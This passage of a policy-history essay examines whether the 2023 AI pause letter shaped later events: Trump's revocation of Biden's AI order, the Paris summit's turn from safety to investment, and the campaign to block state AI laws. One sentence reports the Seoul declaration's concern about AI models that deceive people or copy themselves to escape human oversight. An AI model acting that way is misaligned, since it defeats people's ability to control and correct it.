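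Trump gave his reasons three days after the revocation in the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". It made "global AI dominance" the aim of American policy and called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Trump gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan. He also told them to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify anything that conflicted with the new policy. He did not say which of Biden's measures he considered barriers.

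The White House fact sheet accompanying the replacement order, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025), is blunter than the order itself. It accuses Biden of "onerous and unnecessary government control" and of imposing requirements that would stifle private companies. It mentions free speech only in the last sentence.

| Reason given | Iowa speech, December 2023 | Republican platform, July 2024 | Order 14179, January 2025 | Fact sheet, January 2025 |
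|---|---|---|---|---|
| Censorship or free speech | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ideological bias | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Burdens on innovation | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| American leadership in AI | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| China | No | No | No | No |
| AI risk, or demands for a pause | No | No | No | No |

Censorship, bias and innovation each appear in three of the four texts. American leadership appears only in the two from January 2025. The Cato Institute's later account of the revocation says Trump blamed the order for slowing America in a race against competitors such as China. That is a reasonable guess about whom he wanted to dominate, but none of the four texts mentions China.

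Trump justified the repeal by complaining about "woke" technology and federal bureaucrats, subjects his voters already cared about. He did not present it as a defeat for people who feared AI, though he could easily have done so, because accelerationists had spent more than a year mocking "doomers" and several of their allies now advised him. The table can't prove that nobody around Trump was thinking about the pause, but it suggests that they saw no advantage in talking about it.

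### One revocation among seventy-eight

Trump cancelled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda that day. The AI order was fifty-ninth on the list, between one that ended Covid vaccination requirements for federal workers and one that imposed sanctions over violence in the West Bank. Twenty of the items dated from the first nine days of Biden's term, and three were orders that had revoked earlier presidential actions. Trump then asked for more actions to cancel, and he cancelled a further batch in the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*.

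A president who cancels many of his predecessor's orders hardly needs a special reason to cancel any single one. Trump could also undo Biden's AI policy with a signature, because Biden had acted alone and Congress had passed no general law on AI.

However, the list left out Biden's order of 14 January 2025, which was meant to speed up the construction of AI data centres, even though it included one he signed two days later. Frazier (2025), in *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order*, suggested that Trump might have spared the data centre order because he wanted the industry to grow. When reporters asked Trump about it, he seemed not to know the order but said that it sounded "like it's something that I would like". He revoked it six months later, according to the legal notes in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. So Trump's staff had at least chosen among Biden's AI policies in January,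 and they removed the one he had attacked by name.

If Harris had won, she would presumably have kept the order, which she had helped to launch, even though the pause letter, the TIME essay and the accelerationists would all have been the same. The election therefore decided whether the order survived. The pause debate can't have had much effect on the election, since AI was not a leading concern for voters. Trump mentioned AI once in his 92-minute speech to the Republican convention, to say how much electricity it would need.

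### What ended and what survived

The revocation ended developers' duty to report, the only important part of the order still in effect. Neither the government nor the companies had said much about how the reporting worked, so outsiders can't tell what officials had learned from it or what information they lost when it ended.

Most of the other work was already complete. Givens said that agencies had written their reports and recommendations, and that anyone could still use them. But O'Brien and Parvini (2025) reported in *Trump signs executive order to cull Biden AI policies* that agencies had frozen work on Biden's AI policies even before Trump signed the replacement order. Trump also gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies buy and use AI. Under Biden's rules, agencies had to show that their AI tools were not harming the public, or stop using them.

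Davis Polk reminded its clients that laws on discrimination, employment and consumer protection still applied to AI. The firm also expected the lack of a federal law to encourage more state legislation, which Trump tried to block with another order in December 2025. NetChoice (2025) was still not satisfied, and in October 2025 it sent the White House a list of concerns that began with "lingering Biden-era policies".

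The US AI Safety Institute survived under a different name. After Biden's order, the Commerce Department set up the institute to test leading models, and it was still operating when Trump revoked the order. In June 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that national security had served as a cover for censorship and regulation. The renamed center kept testing models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, under voluntary agreements with developers.

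Dropping "safety" from the AI Safety Institute's name is better evidence of hostility to risk warnings than anything in the two January orders. But Lutnick's explanation was close to the one Trump had given in Iowa, and the government kept the work most closely related to catastrophe.

### Could the letter have provoked the repeal indirectly?

The Associated Press report on the revocation mentions Elon Musk's 2023 call for a moratorium as background, not as a cause of the repeal. Musk made that call well before he began advising Trump, and by the time of the repeal he was warning about "woke AI". Private conversations such as the dinner with Andreessen and Horowitz left no public record, so a memoir or a leaked memo could still show that somebody raised the pause with Trump.

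The letter may also have contributed to the repeal indirectly, by helping to produce the order. According to the R Street Institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*, Thierer called the platform's promise to repeal the order an "unsurprising backlash" against Biden's "overzealous" attempt to make AI policy alone. This fits Patashnik's theory much better than a backlash against the pause does, because the government had actually enacted the order and the people it affected organised against it.

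The pause letter probably did help a little to bring about Biden's order. It added to the alarm about AI in 2023, and the order's reporting duty resembled what safety campaigners had requested. But the White House had drafted a blueprint for an AI "bill of rights" before ChatGPT appeared, and it would have had to respond to ChatGPT in some way even without the letter. Biden's deputy chief of staff said the president's worries grew after he watched a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI.

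Even if the letter mattered more than this, the repeal would be a poor example of an extreme demand damaging a moderate one. The letter would have helped bring about moderate regulation, which opponents then attacked as an abuse of presidential power and a burden on business. Campaigners who had won the same reporting duty without mentioning a pause would have faced the same lobbyists and, after November 2024, the same president.

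## Why did the Paris summit turn from safety to investment?

The Paris summit turned from safety to investment mainly because its host, France, had wanted AI companies and money since 2023. Governments met there on 10 and 11 February 2025, three weeks after Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. Trump's return made the turn sharper, but the French had dropped "safety" from the summit's name while Biden was still president. Neither the French nor JD Vance, who spoke for the United States, argued against a pause.

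### What governments signed

Britain called the first summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, to find next steps for "the safe development of frontier AI", according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the European Union warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, intended or not. They worried most about cyberattacks, biotechnology and disinformation. The declaration was not binding, and its remedies were mild. Governments would share research and develop safety tests, and each would write its own policies, preferably "pro-innovation and proportionate" ones.

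At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, safety became one of three goals, alongside innovation and inclusivity, but the safety text was no weaker. In *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), a copy of the summit's agreements from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, ministers were more specific about the risks than anyone had been at Bletchley. They described models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons, or that could escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. They wanted to work out the thresholds at which such risks become severe, and to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France.

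Those thresholds are missing from the Paris statement. The text published by the Prime Minister of Canada lists six priorities, mostly about access, trustworthy systems, innovation, jobs, the environment and international cooperation. In the one short paragraph on safety, the signatories praise the earlier summits, note the voluntary commitments that came out of them, and promise more work on transparency and on risks to "information integrity". They don't mention frontier models, weapons or loss of control.

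| | Bletchley, November 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | AI Safety Summit | AI Seoul Summit | AI Action Summit |
| Main goals | Safe development of frontier AI | Safety, innovation, inclusivity | Access, trust, innovation, jobs, sustainability, cooperation |
| Gravest danger in the text | Catastrophic harm | Weapons; systems that evade human control | Damage to information integrity |
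| Signatories | 28 countries and the EU | 10 countries and the EU (leaders); 27 and the EU (ministers) | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission |
| United States | Yes | Yes | No |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes | No |
| China | Yes | No | Yes |

The turn to investment happened in the speeches and announcements around the Paris statement. Investment comes up only once in the statement itself, in a passage about energy, and the rest reads more like a United Nations text on development. According to the University of Arizona's *Vice President Vance Attends AI Action Summit* (2025), President Emmanuel Macron built the event around innovation, investment, sustainability and inclusion.

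### How France changed its mind

Kraus (2025) notes in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* that France proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models. About eighteen months later, in late 2023, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing such rules. The three governments argued for voluntary self-regulation, so that European developers could compete in "the global race of AI".

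France endorsed the Bletchley Declaration at about the same time. The two positions were compatible because the AI Act would have imposed costs on French companies and the declaration did not.

The most important company was Mistral, a Paris start-up that raised €105 million in June 2023 to build large language models. Kraus describes Cédric O, Macron's former secretary of state for digital affairs and a founding member of his party, as one of its co-founders. O warned that high compliance costs could kill Mistral. He was objecting to moderate regulation. A pause would probably have affected the company less, because its models were nowhere near the level of GPT-4.

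The pause letter came during the eighteen months in which France changed its position, but so did ChatGPT, the founding of Mistral and a rush of investment into AI, and those events gave French officials a domestic AI industry to protect. France lost part of the argument, because the EU kept its rules for general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most capable.

In March 2024 a commission appointed by the French government published a national AI strategy. The economist Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot, a former telecoms executive, chaired the commission, and its members included Mistral's chief executive Arthur Mensch, Cédric O, and Yann LeCun, who had publicly opposed the pause letter. The commission asked for about €5 billion a year over five years and worried chiefly that France would fall behind. LeCun's membership is the most direct link between opposition to the pause and French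 policy, but he was one of about fifteen members and had dismissed fears of hostile machines long before the letter.

Bouverot, Macron's envoy for the summit, called the earlier focus on catastrophic risk something of a science-fiction moment and wanted to move the conversation on. She was criticizing warnings about that risk. People who call for a pause believe those warnings, but so did the governments that signed at Bletchley, which had not called for one.

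The French had chosen the summit's new name at least five months before Americans elected Trump. In May 2024 the leaders in Seoul, including Biden's representatives, wrote that they looked forward to "the upcoming AI Action Summit to be held in France".

On the eve of the summit Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI, much of it foreign money for data centres. He compared it with Stargate, the $500 billion American data-centre project that Trump had presented in January. The two are similar relative to population, at roughly €1,500 and $1,500 a head, although totals like these include plans that may come to nothing. DW reported that Macron also called for less red tape while defending "trustworthy AI". He was competing with American spending, and calls for a six-month pause had little to do with his announcement.

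### What Vance was arguing against

Vance spoke on the second day. According to Roll Call's full transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he began by saying that he would discuss AI opportunity and not safety, the theme of the first summit. He then promised that American AI would remain the world's standard, that the government would avoid excessive regulation, that AI systems would be free of ideological bias, and that American workers would benefit.

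Vance's examples of bad regulation were European. He accused the EU's Digital Services Act of making companies police opinions, and said that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, burdened small firms with endless legal costs. Both laws are older than ChatGPT, and neither limits the training of AI models. He didn't mention the AI Act by name. He complained about reports that foreign governments were "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, which sounds more like a trade dispute than a quarrel with people who fear extinction from AI.

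Vance's best-known line came in a passage on energy, where he said the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories. He was mocking risk warnings, or at least the habit of discussing them at summits.

Vance also told the audience to be suspicious when "a massive incumbent" asks for safety regulation, because the rule might serve the company rather than the public. He had said much the same at a Senate hearing in July 2024, and the argument resembles Marc Andreessen's complaint about "bootleggers". Vance promised a level playing field for "big tech, little tech and all other developers", and Andreessen's firm had made "little tech" a slogan the previous summer. This is good evidence that the speech drew on the investors' campaign, which was mostly about licences and taxes.

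Vance's point about incumbents was also out of date. Sam Altman had suggested licences in 2023, but in 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed California's SB 1047. Applying Vance's test consistently in 2025 would have meant asking why the largest companies wanted fewer rules.

Two passages in Vance's speech come close to answering calls for a pause. Early on, he said that restricting AI's development "now" would paralyse a promising technology and unfairly help incumbents. At the end, he described holding the Marquis de Lafayette's sword, a weapon that is dangerous in the wrong hands, and warned against deciding "to hold ourselves back" from AI because of the same danger. Supporters of a pause could reasonably think these remarks applied to them. But a halt to frontier training would stop the leading companies first, so his point about incumbents makes more sense as a complaint about rules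 that only large companies can afford to follow. He never mentioned a pause, a moratorium or extinction, and he finished by saying that concerns about safety would not all "go out the window".

Vance's American admirers interpreted the speech similarly. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised it as a rejection of risk-averse, European-style regulation. Richards (2025), of the US Chamber of Commerce, welcomed a "much-needed paradigm shift" away from the safety agenda of the British and Korean summits.

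### Why two governments refused to sign

The Paris statement was finished before Vance arrived, so his speech did not weaken it. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) shows that the text went to EU governments on 7 February. All of them had voted to endorse it by the evening before the speech, according to the Council's *End of Written Procedure* (2025).

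American officials may have influenced the communique earlier. The Independent's *AI communique did not reflect UK’s stance on ‘opportunity and security’* (2025) mentions reports that they had questioned its wording, which reportedly included "sustainable and inclusive AI". Some safety advocates believe that the Americans also refused any mention of existential risk. Washington had cancelled plans for US AI Safety Institute staff to attend. But the government gave no reasons on the day, Reuters reported, and the Law Gazette found that it had declined to set any out.

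Britain complained that the statement did too little. A spokesperson said in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and avoided harder questions about national security. LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025) reports that Downing Street also thought it failed to reflect British policy on opportunity. The government denied that it was following Washington. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, found it hard to pinpoint what in the declaration ministers disagreed with. His doubt was reasonable, since Britain had signed vaguer sentences at Bletchley. In July, Twycross (2025), a minister answering a question from the House of Lords, still gave the same reasons in almost the same words.

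The Law Gazette wrote that the two governments had refused "apparently for contrary reasons". If so, only one refusal could have been a reaction against safety.

On 14 February, three days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kraus notes that some might call the change cosmetic, but that the institute also said it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", although in 2023 it had promised to study bias and misinformation. Trump's party associated those subjects with censorship. The institute kept its work on biological and chemical weapons and on cyberattacks, which was closest to the warnings of 2023.

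The renaming fits the same shift in its wording and timing, and the government may also have had Washington in mind. It is poor evidence of hostility to people who fear a catastrophe, because the government kept the subjects that concern them and dropped the rest. The American institute changed in much the same way four months later.

### What happened in New Delhi

India, which had co-hosted the Paris summit, held the next one in February 2026 and called it the AI Impact Summit. This time the Americans and the British signed the final declaration. Hindustan Times' *US, Russia, China among over 80 nations to sign New Delhi AI* (2026) counted 88 countries and international organisations as signatories, and by June Sina's *《AI影响峰会宣言》签署* (2026) put the number at 91. The Indian technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said India had secured more than $250 billion in commitments to invest in infrastructure.

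One of the declaration's seven themes was secure and trusted AI. Financial Express' *AI summit ends with vision for collaborative AI* reports a plan for a "Trusted AI Commons", a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice. Vaishnaw said that safety and trust were "at the centre". The signatories seem to have meant reliable systems that people would be willing to use, whereas the Seoul ministers worried about machines that escape control.

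America's signature on the New Delhi text also suggests that its refusal to sign in Paris was not a matter of principle. The text is as much about sharing the benefits of AI as the Paris one was, but it offers more reassurance to a government that dislikes foreign rules. Millennium Post's *AI for All* (2026) quotes a promise to cooperate "while respecting national sovereignty" and describes the charter on access to AI as voluntary.

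India is a useful comparison because calls for a pause had been much less prominent there than in the United States or Britain, yet its government still chose an agenda of access, growth and investment. Countries that don't build frontier models have an obvious reason to care more about access to AI than about slowing it down, and they made up most of the signatories in both Paris and New Delhi.

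### Which explanation fits best

French industrial policy explains the summit's name, its agenda and the €109 billion in investment. It was in place by late 2023, before any of them.

European worry about competitiveness became acute after France had already changed course. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, told the EU that it needed up to €800 billion of extra investment a year and that its technology rules burdened young companies. His report made the French view respectable in the rest of Europe, and may help to explain why no EU government held out for a stronger safety text. Kraus quotes the president of the Council on Foreign Relations as saying that Europeans at the Munich Security Conference, held days after the Paris summit, were concerned that their regulatory approach "might leave them further and further behind".

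The change of government in Washington explains Vance's tone and the missing American signature. It probably influenced other governments afterwards. Kraus found that the G7, a group of large rich democracies, did not use the word "safety" in its June 2025 statement on AI. But Kraus also found that the G7's early documents on AI, from 2016 to 2018, focused mostly on its benefits, though they did not ignore the risks. The heavy emphasis on risk came in 2023, after ChatGPT, and was the exception over this longer period.

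Leicht, writing soon after Paris, credits the Bletchley summit to Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, who had met prominent safety advocates repeatedly. Sunak lost the general election of July 2024. Leicht thinks the advocates' method stopped working for other reasons as well. In 2023 politicians knew that they didn't understand AI and welcomed expert briefings, and the experts could attach policy proposals to them. By 2025 politicians thought they understood the subject. AI safety also had a reputation as Biden-era regulation, and anyone could look up which side an expert had taken on SB 1047. In polls, voters supported safety rules but did not rank them among the issues they cared about.

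Leicht supports the movement's aims and was looking for its mistakes, so he had good reason to mention the pause campaign if he thought it had done serious damage. He comes closest when he says that the few attempts to reach the general public had "either backfired" or come from fringe groups with little message discipline. He may well have had pause campaigners in mind, but he doesn't name them, and he writes much less about this than about the link with the Democrats.

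Other people who feared a catastrophe responded to the Paris summit with more anger than analysis. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it a missed opportunity, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell accused it of negligence on an unprecedented scale. Kraus quotes a commentator's joke about the "Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit". The Oxford ethicists Tasioulas, Cofone and Green also regretted the lack of progress on regulation in *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, but they welcomed the move away from the language of AI safety. Their reaction resembles that of Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender to the pause letter, and it meant that safety advocates in Paris could not count on the support of everyone who wanted regulation.

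The letter may have contributed to that division. It also helped create the mood in which Sunak could call a summit about catastrophe, so it had a small part in establishing the focus on safety that the French abandoned. Without the letter, Mistral would still have lobbied against the AI Act, Macron would still have wanted data centres, and Trump would still have sent Vance. Bouverot would have had a little less talk of catastrophe to dismiss, but most of it would have remained, because the extinction statement warned of catastrophe without calling for a pause.

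## Where did the campaign to block state AI laws come from?

The campaign to block state AI laws came mainly from an old business complaint about having to follow fifty different sets of rules. The complaint became urgent in 2024, when state legislators introduced hundreds of AI bills, Colorado passed a law against discrimination by AI systems, and California came close to regulating frontier AI with SB 1047. When Adam Thierer proposed a federal moratorium on state AI laws that May, he mentioned the pause letter and called for a pause on regulation instead. But he had been arguing against AI regulation before the letter appeared, and he did not mention it when he took his proposal to the House of Representatives a year later.

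### The "learning period"

Congress can override, or pre-empt, state laws on subjects the Constitution lets it regulate, including trade between states. Companies that sell nationwide often ask it to. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, identified online privacy as the nearest precedent for the AI dispute. States passed privacy laws because Congress had not, and federal lawmakers, especially Republicans, urged Congress to replace them with a single standard. Disagreement over whether to do so has blocked recent attempts to pass a federal privacy law. AI companies therefore had an existing argument for pre-emption that didn't depend on anyone calling for a pause.

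Thierer, a fellow at the free-market R Street Institute, had been writing about technology policy for three decades. In July 2022 he published an article asking why the United States was following the European Union on AI regulation, and that November he co-wrote a paper on a "coming onslaught" of rules about algorithmic fairness. *On Pausing AI*, his Technology Liberation Front blog post of 7 April 2023 about the Future of Life Institute's letter, lists both. In it he called Eliezer Yudkowsky's talk of airstrikes "quite insane". He and two co-authors had just written that the pause America most needed was one on "dystopian AI thinking". They thought existing laws on civil rights, consumer protection and defective products could deal with most of the problems.

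He reused the joke the following year. On 29 May 2024 he proposed a "learning period" moratorium, and Tech Policy Press' *Why Both Sides Are Right and Wrong About a Moratorium* credits him as the first to suggest it. He reprinted the proposal in his testimony to a congressional committee a few days later. Thierer (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential to Fuel Economic Growth and Improve Governance*, began by saying that some critics wanted to pause AI, linking to the Institute's letter, but that the pause most needed was on "overzealous regulatory proposals". His reasons were that there were more than 700 federal and state AI proposals, Colorado had just passed its law, California was moving ahead with its frontier bill, Joe Biden had issued his executive order, and China was competing for leadership.

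His case for a moratorium does not depend on the letter, and it would be just as strong without the first half of his opening sentence. He did complain of "fear-based" policy and "dystopian sci-fi plots", a criticism aimed at people who warn of catastrophe, but he applied it to state legislators in general.

Thierer's moratorium would have restrained the federal government as well as the states. Congress would have blocked any new general AI regulator, licensing scheme or open-ended liability for algorithms, and would have overridden state laws that interfered with a national market. He accepted that states would have to keep some powers, such as those over education, insurance and law enforcement. The delay would give small firms room to grow and officials time to learn which problems needed new rules.

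Anyone who feared that a learning period for AI would never end could have cited the same two precedents he offered as reassurance. Congress temporarily stopped states from imposing special taxes on internet access in 1998 and made the ban permanent in 2016. A 2004 law limiting federal regulation of commercial human spaceflight is due to expire in 2028.

By April 2025, Thierer no longer cited the pause in his case for blocking state AI laws. In *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Thierer (2025) told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that state legislators had introduced more than 900 AI bills in three months, compared with 743 in all of 2024. He quoted a venture capital firm's warning that a patchwork of laws would "cripple Little Tech", using a term that Andreessen Horowitz had made its slogan. He also quoted Colorado's governor,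 Jared Polis, a Democrat who had signed his state's law with misgivings and asked Congress to "limit and preempt" the burden of differing state rules.

The number of bills introduced is a poor measure of the burden on companies, because most never become law. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the industry counted 1,134 bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, or about 12 percent. Companies do still have to track the bills that fail and hire people to oppose them.

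Thierer said that a moratorium should "at a minimum" stop states from regulating the power or capabilities of large models, and he cited SB 1047 and similar bills in New York, Illinois and Massachusetts. The safety campaign therefore had some influence on his proposal, but through bills for moderate regulation rather than calls for a pause. In testimony to the House, Thierer described American companies as caught between a "Brussels Effect" and a "Sacramento Effect", meaning European and Californian rules. Bradley (2025), the policy chief of the US Chamber of Commerce, likewise cited inconsistent state laws and competition from China in arguing for a "national learning period".

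### A ten-year moratorium in a budget bill

Republicans in Congress and the White House turned the idea into a series of proposals that used different legal tools.

| Attempt | How it would have limited the states | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| House budget bill, May 2025 | Banned enforcement of state AI laws for ten years | The Senate rewrote it |
| Senate budget bill, June 2025 | Tied the ban to federal broadband money | The Senate struck it, 99–1 |
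| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Steered federal AI money away from states with burdensome rules | Became policy but overrode no law |
| Defence bill, autumn 2025 | Would have overridden state laws by statute | Congress left it out |
| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | Lawsuits, and conditions on leftover broadband money | Colorado rewrote its law before a ruling |
| FTC policy statement, July 2026 | Claimed that existing federal law already overrides some state laws | Still a proposal in November 2026 |
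| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Would bar new state duties on frontier developers in three areas | Its Democratic sponsor is rewriting it |

The House version was the simplest. For ten years, it would have barred states and localities from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, though the laws would have stayed on the books. The Consumer Choice Center's *A federal regulatory moratorium on state AI rules*, which supported the moratorium, quotes this wording. The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank that opposed the moratorium, describes its exemption for criminal laws as narrow.

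Pre-emption usually replaces state rules with a federal one, but Congress had no federal AI law to put in their place, and Donald Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI four months earlier. Supporters said that general laws on matters such as fraud and discrimination would still apply, but a state that thought those laws were inadequate would have had to wait a decade before it could act.

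Republicans put the moratorium in a budget bill because the Senate can pass one with a simple majority, whereas most legislation needs 60 of its 100 votes. Such a bill must follow the Byrd Rule, which excludes provisions that are mainly about something other than the budget. A plain ban on state AI laws had little to do with the budget, so Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, proposed requiring states to observe the moratorium to remain eligible for additional funds from BEAD, the federal programme that pays for broadband networks. Cruz's side also renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause", according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*.

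The amount at stake was in dispute. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that states regulating AI would lose access only to the bill's $500 million of new money. In *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, an analysis of the revised text, Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that officials could withdraw all of the $42.45 billion already committed to the states, then offer it back with the moratorium attached. For example, if a state had been promised $1 billion and its share of the new fund was $12 million, keeping its AI laws would cost it $12 million on the narrow reading but could cost it the $1 billion on Cantwell's.

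The Center for American Progress thought even this understated the effect, because the plain text bound every state, including those that didn't want broadband money. The Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on its rules, accepted Cruz's proposal. But the lawyers Arnold and Bullock still thought its effect on existing grants was a problem (*Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, 2025).

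### Why the Senate struck it out

Opponents of the moratorium on state AI laws included 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, and legislators from all fifty states. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a statement from Cantwell, conservative and liberal organisations joined them, "from the Heritage Foundation to the Center for American Progress". More than 140 groups, including universities and trade unions, signed an open letter against the moratorium.

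Many of these people were defending laws they already had. Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) reported that some Republican senators valued their own states' AI rules and did not want to put popular internet grants at risk. Other opponents worried about children. An opinion article at Fox News argued that the House definition of "automated decision systems" was broad enough to cover the software that chooses what TikTok and Instagram show users. If so, the moratorium could have undone laws in at least twelve states that require parental consent or age checks.

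Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, decided the outcome. She first agreed with Cruz on a compromise that cut the moratorium to five years and exempted certain state laws, but abandoned it on 30 June. MeriTalk's *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium From Bill* quotes her as saying it could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She wanted Congress to pass laws on children's safety and privacy before it blocked the states' laws, so she might have accepted pre-emption with a federal law attached.

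Early on 1 July, during an all-night session, the Senate voted 99–1 for an amendment from Blackburn and Cantwell that removed the moratorium. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. The margin exaggerates the opposition to the moratorium, since Cruz himself voted to remove it. The budget bill later passed 51–50, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie, so its managers could not risk losing senators over a side issue. Once the compromise failed, few senators had any reason to vote for a provision that was going to lose. The moratorium still had powerful backers. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) called it the top priority of large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, and named the White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios among its supporters.

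Anton Leicht, who distrusts popular campaigns for AI safety, credits the result to public feeling. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, written two months after the vote, he said that popular support for regulating AI had reached senators through Blackburn and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. He thought it worked because senators believed the opposition was genuine. PauseAI, a protest group that wants a halt to frontier AI, had also campaigned against the moratorium, but Leicht wrote that its contribution "paled dramatically in comparison to the Bannon-led push".

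Leicht was arguing against building a mass movement, so he had a reason to describe the opposition as spontaneous and PauseAI as marginal. But the list of opponents supports his account. It included forty attorneys general, who could see without a protest group's help that they were about to lose the power to enforce their own laws. Of the events of 2025, this one best fits Eric Patashnik's account of backlash, because the proposal threatened officials with a specific loss and they had the standing and the Senate allies to stop it.

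### From grant conditions to lawsuits

The White House published its AI Action Plan three weeks after the vote. The plan told agencies with discretionary AI funding to consider a state's AI rules and limit grants where those rules might make the money less effective. It also asked the Federal Communications Commission to examine whether state AI laws interfered with the commission's work. But the plan also said that Washington should respect states' right to pass prudent laws that did not unduly restrict innovation. Because an agency can impose only the conditions that Congress allows, the plan threatened far less money than Cruz's bill had, as Cantwell read it.

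In November, House Republican leaders were considering adding a clause pre-empting state AI laws to the defence authorisation bill instead, according to the Center for American Progress. Lawmakers attach unrelated proposals to this bill because Congress passes it every year. The Byrd Rule does not apply to it, but supporters of pre-emption would have needed Democratic votes in the Senate. Congress passed the bill without the clause.

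On 11 December 2025 Trump acted alone, issuing Executive Order 14365. It told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for broadband money not needed for building networks. The Commerce Department was to publish a list of such laws by 11 March 2026. It still had not done so in late April, the law firm Jenner & Block noted in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026).

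A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, as Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, pointed out at the time. The task force can only ask judges to strike down a law because it violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) tried a related argument, voting to seek comment on a policy statement that a federal regulatory scheme would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted. Butler's group replied that the commission had no power to override state laws this way.

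The first big test was in Colorado. Elon Musk's company xAI sued the state on 9 April 2026, claiming that its AI law compelled speech, burdened trade between states, was too vague, and denied equal protection. The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) says this appears to have been the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law.

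The government opposed Colorado's law for reasons unrelated to catastrophe or a pause. The law required developers and users of AI in areas such as mortgages, college admissions and hiring to disclose information and prevent discrimination, with an exception for systems meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. The Justice Department (2026) attacked that exception, and an official said that laws like Colorado's "force AI models to produce false results or promote ideological bias". Trump's party had made the same objection, about "woke" technology, to Biden's order. According to Jenner & Block, the government's complaint didn't mention effects on other states, although the cost of a patchwork of state laws had been the main argument for pre-emption.

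The pressure seems to have worked before any court ruled. On 14 May, Polis signed a narrower replacement based mostly on notifying people. But he had never liked the original and might have wanted to change it anyway.

In Minnesota the federal government chose a worse target, a ban on "nudification" that only one legislator in either chamber had opposed. The law prohibits using AI to turn a real person's photograph into a sexual image, and companies face penalties of up to $500,000. xAI sued in late July, days before the law took effect, and the Justice Department filed in its support, according to *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026). On 4 September the judge refused to suspend the law, ruling that the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State" (CBS News, *Minnesota's AI nudification ban can go into effect during Musk lawsuit*). xAI appealed the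 same day, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (2026). It had also sued over a California law on disclosing training data and lost its first request to block it.

Musk's company xAI has thus been the most active plaintiff against state AI laws, although Musk signed the pause letter and supported SB 1047. He isn't necessarily being inconsistent, because the Colorado and Minnesota laws that xAI challenged don't regulate frontier models as such. But his part in the lawsuits doesn't fit well with the view that pre-emption is retaliation by people who were frightened by the prospect of a pause.

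### What the states passed meanwhile

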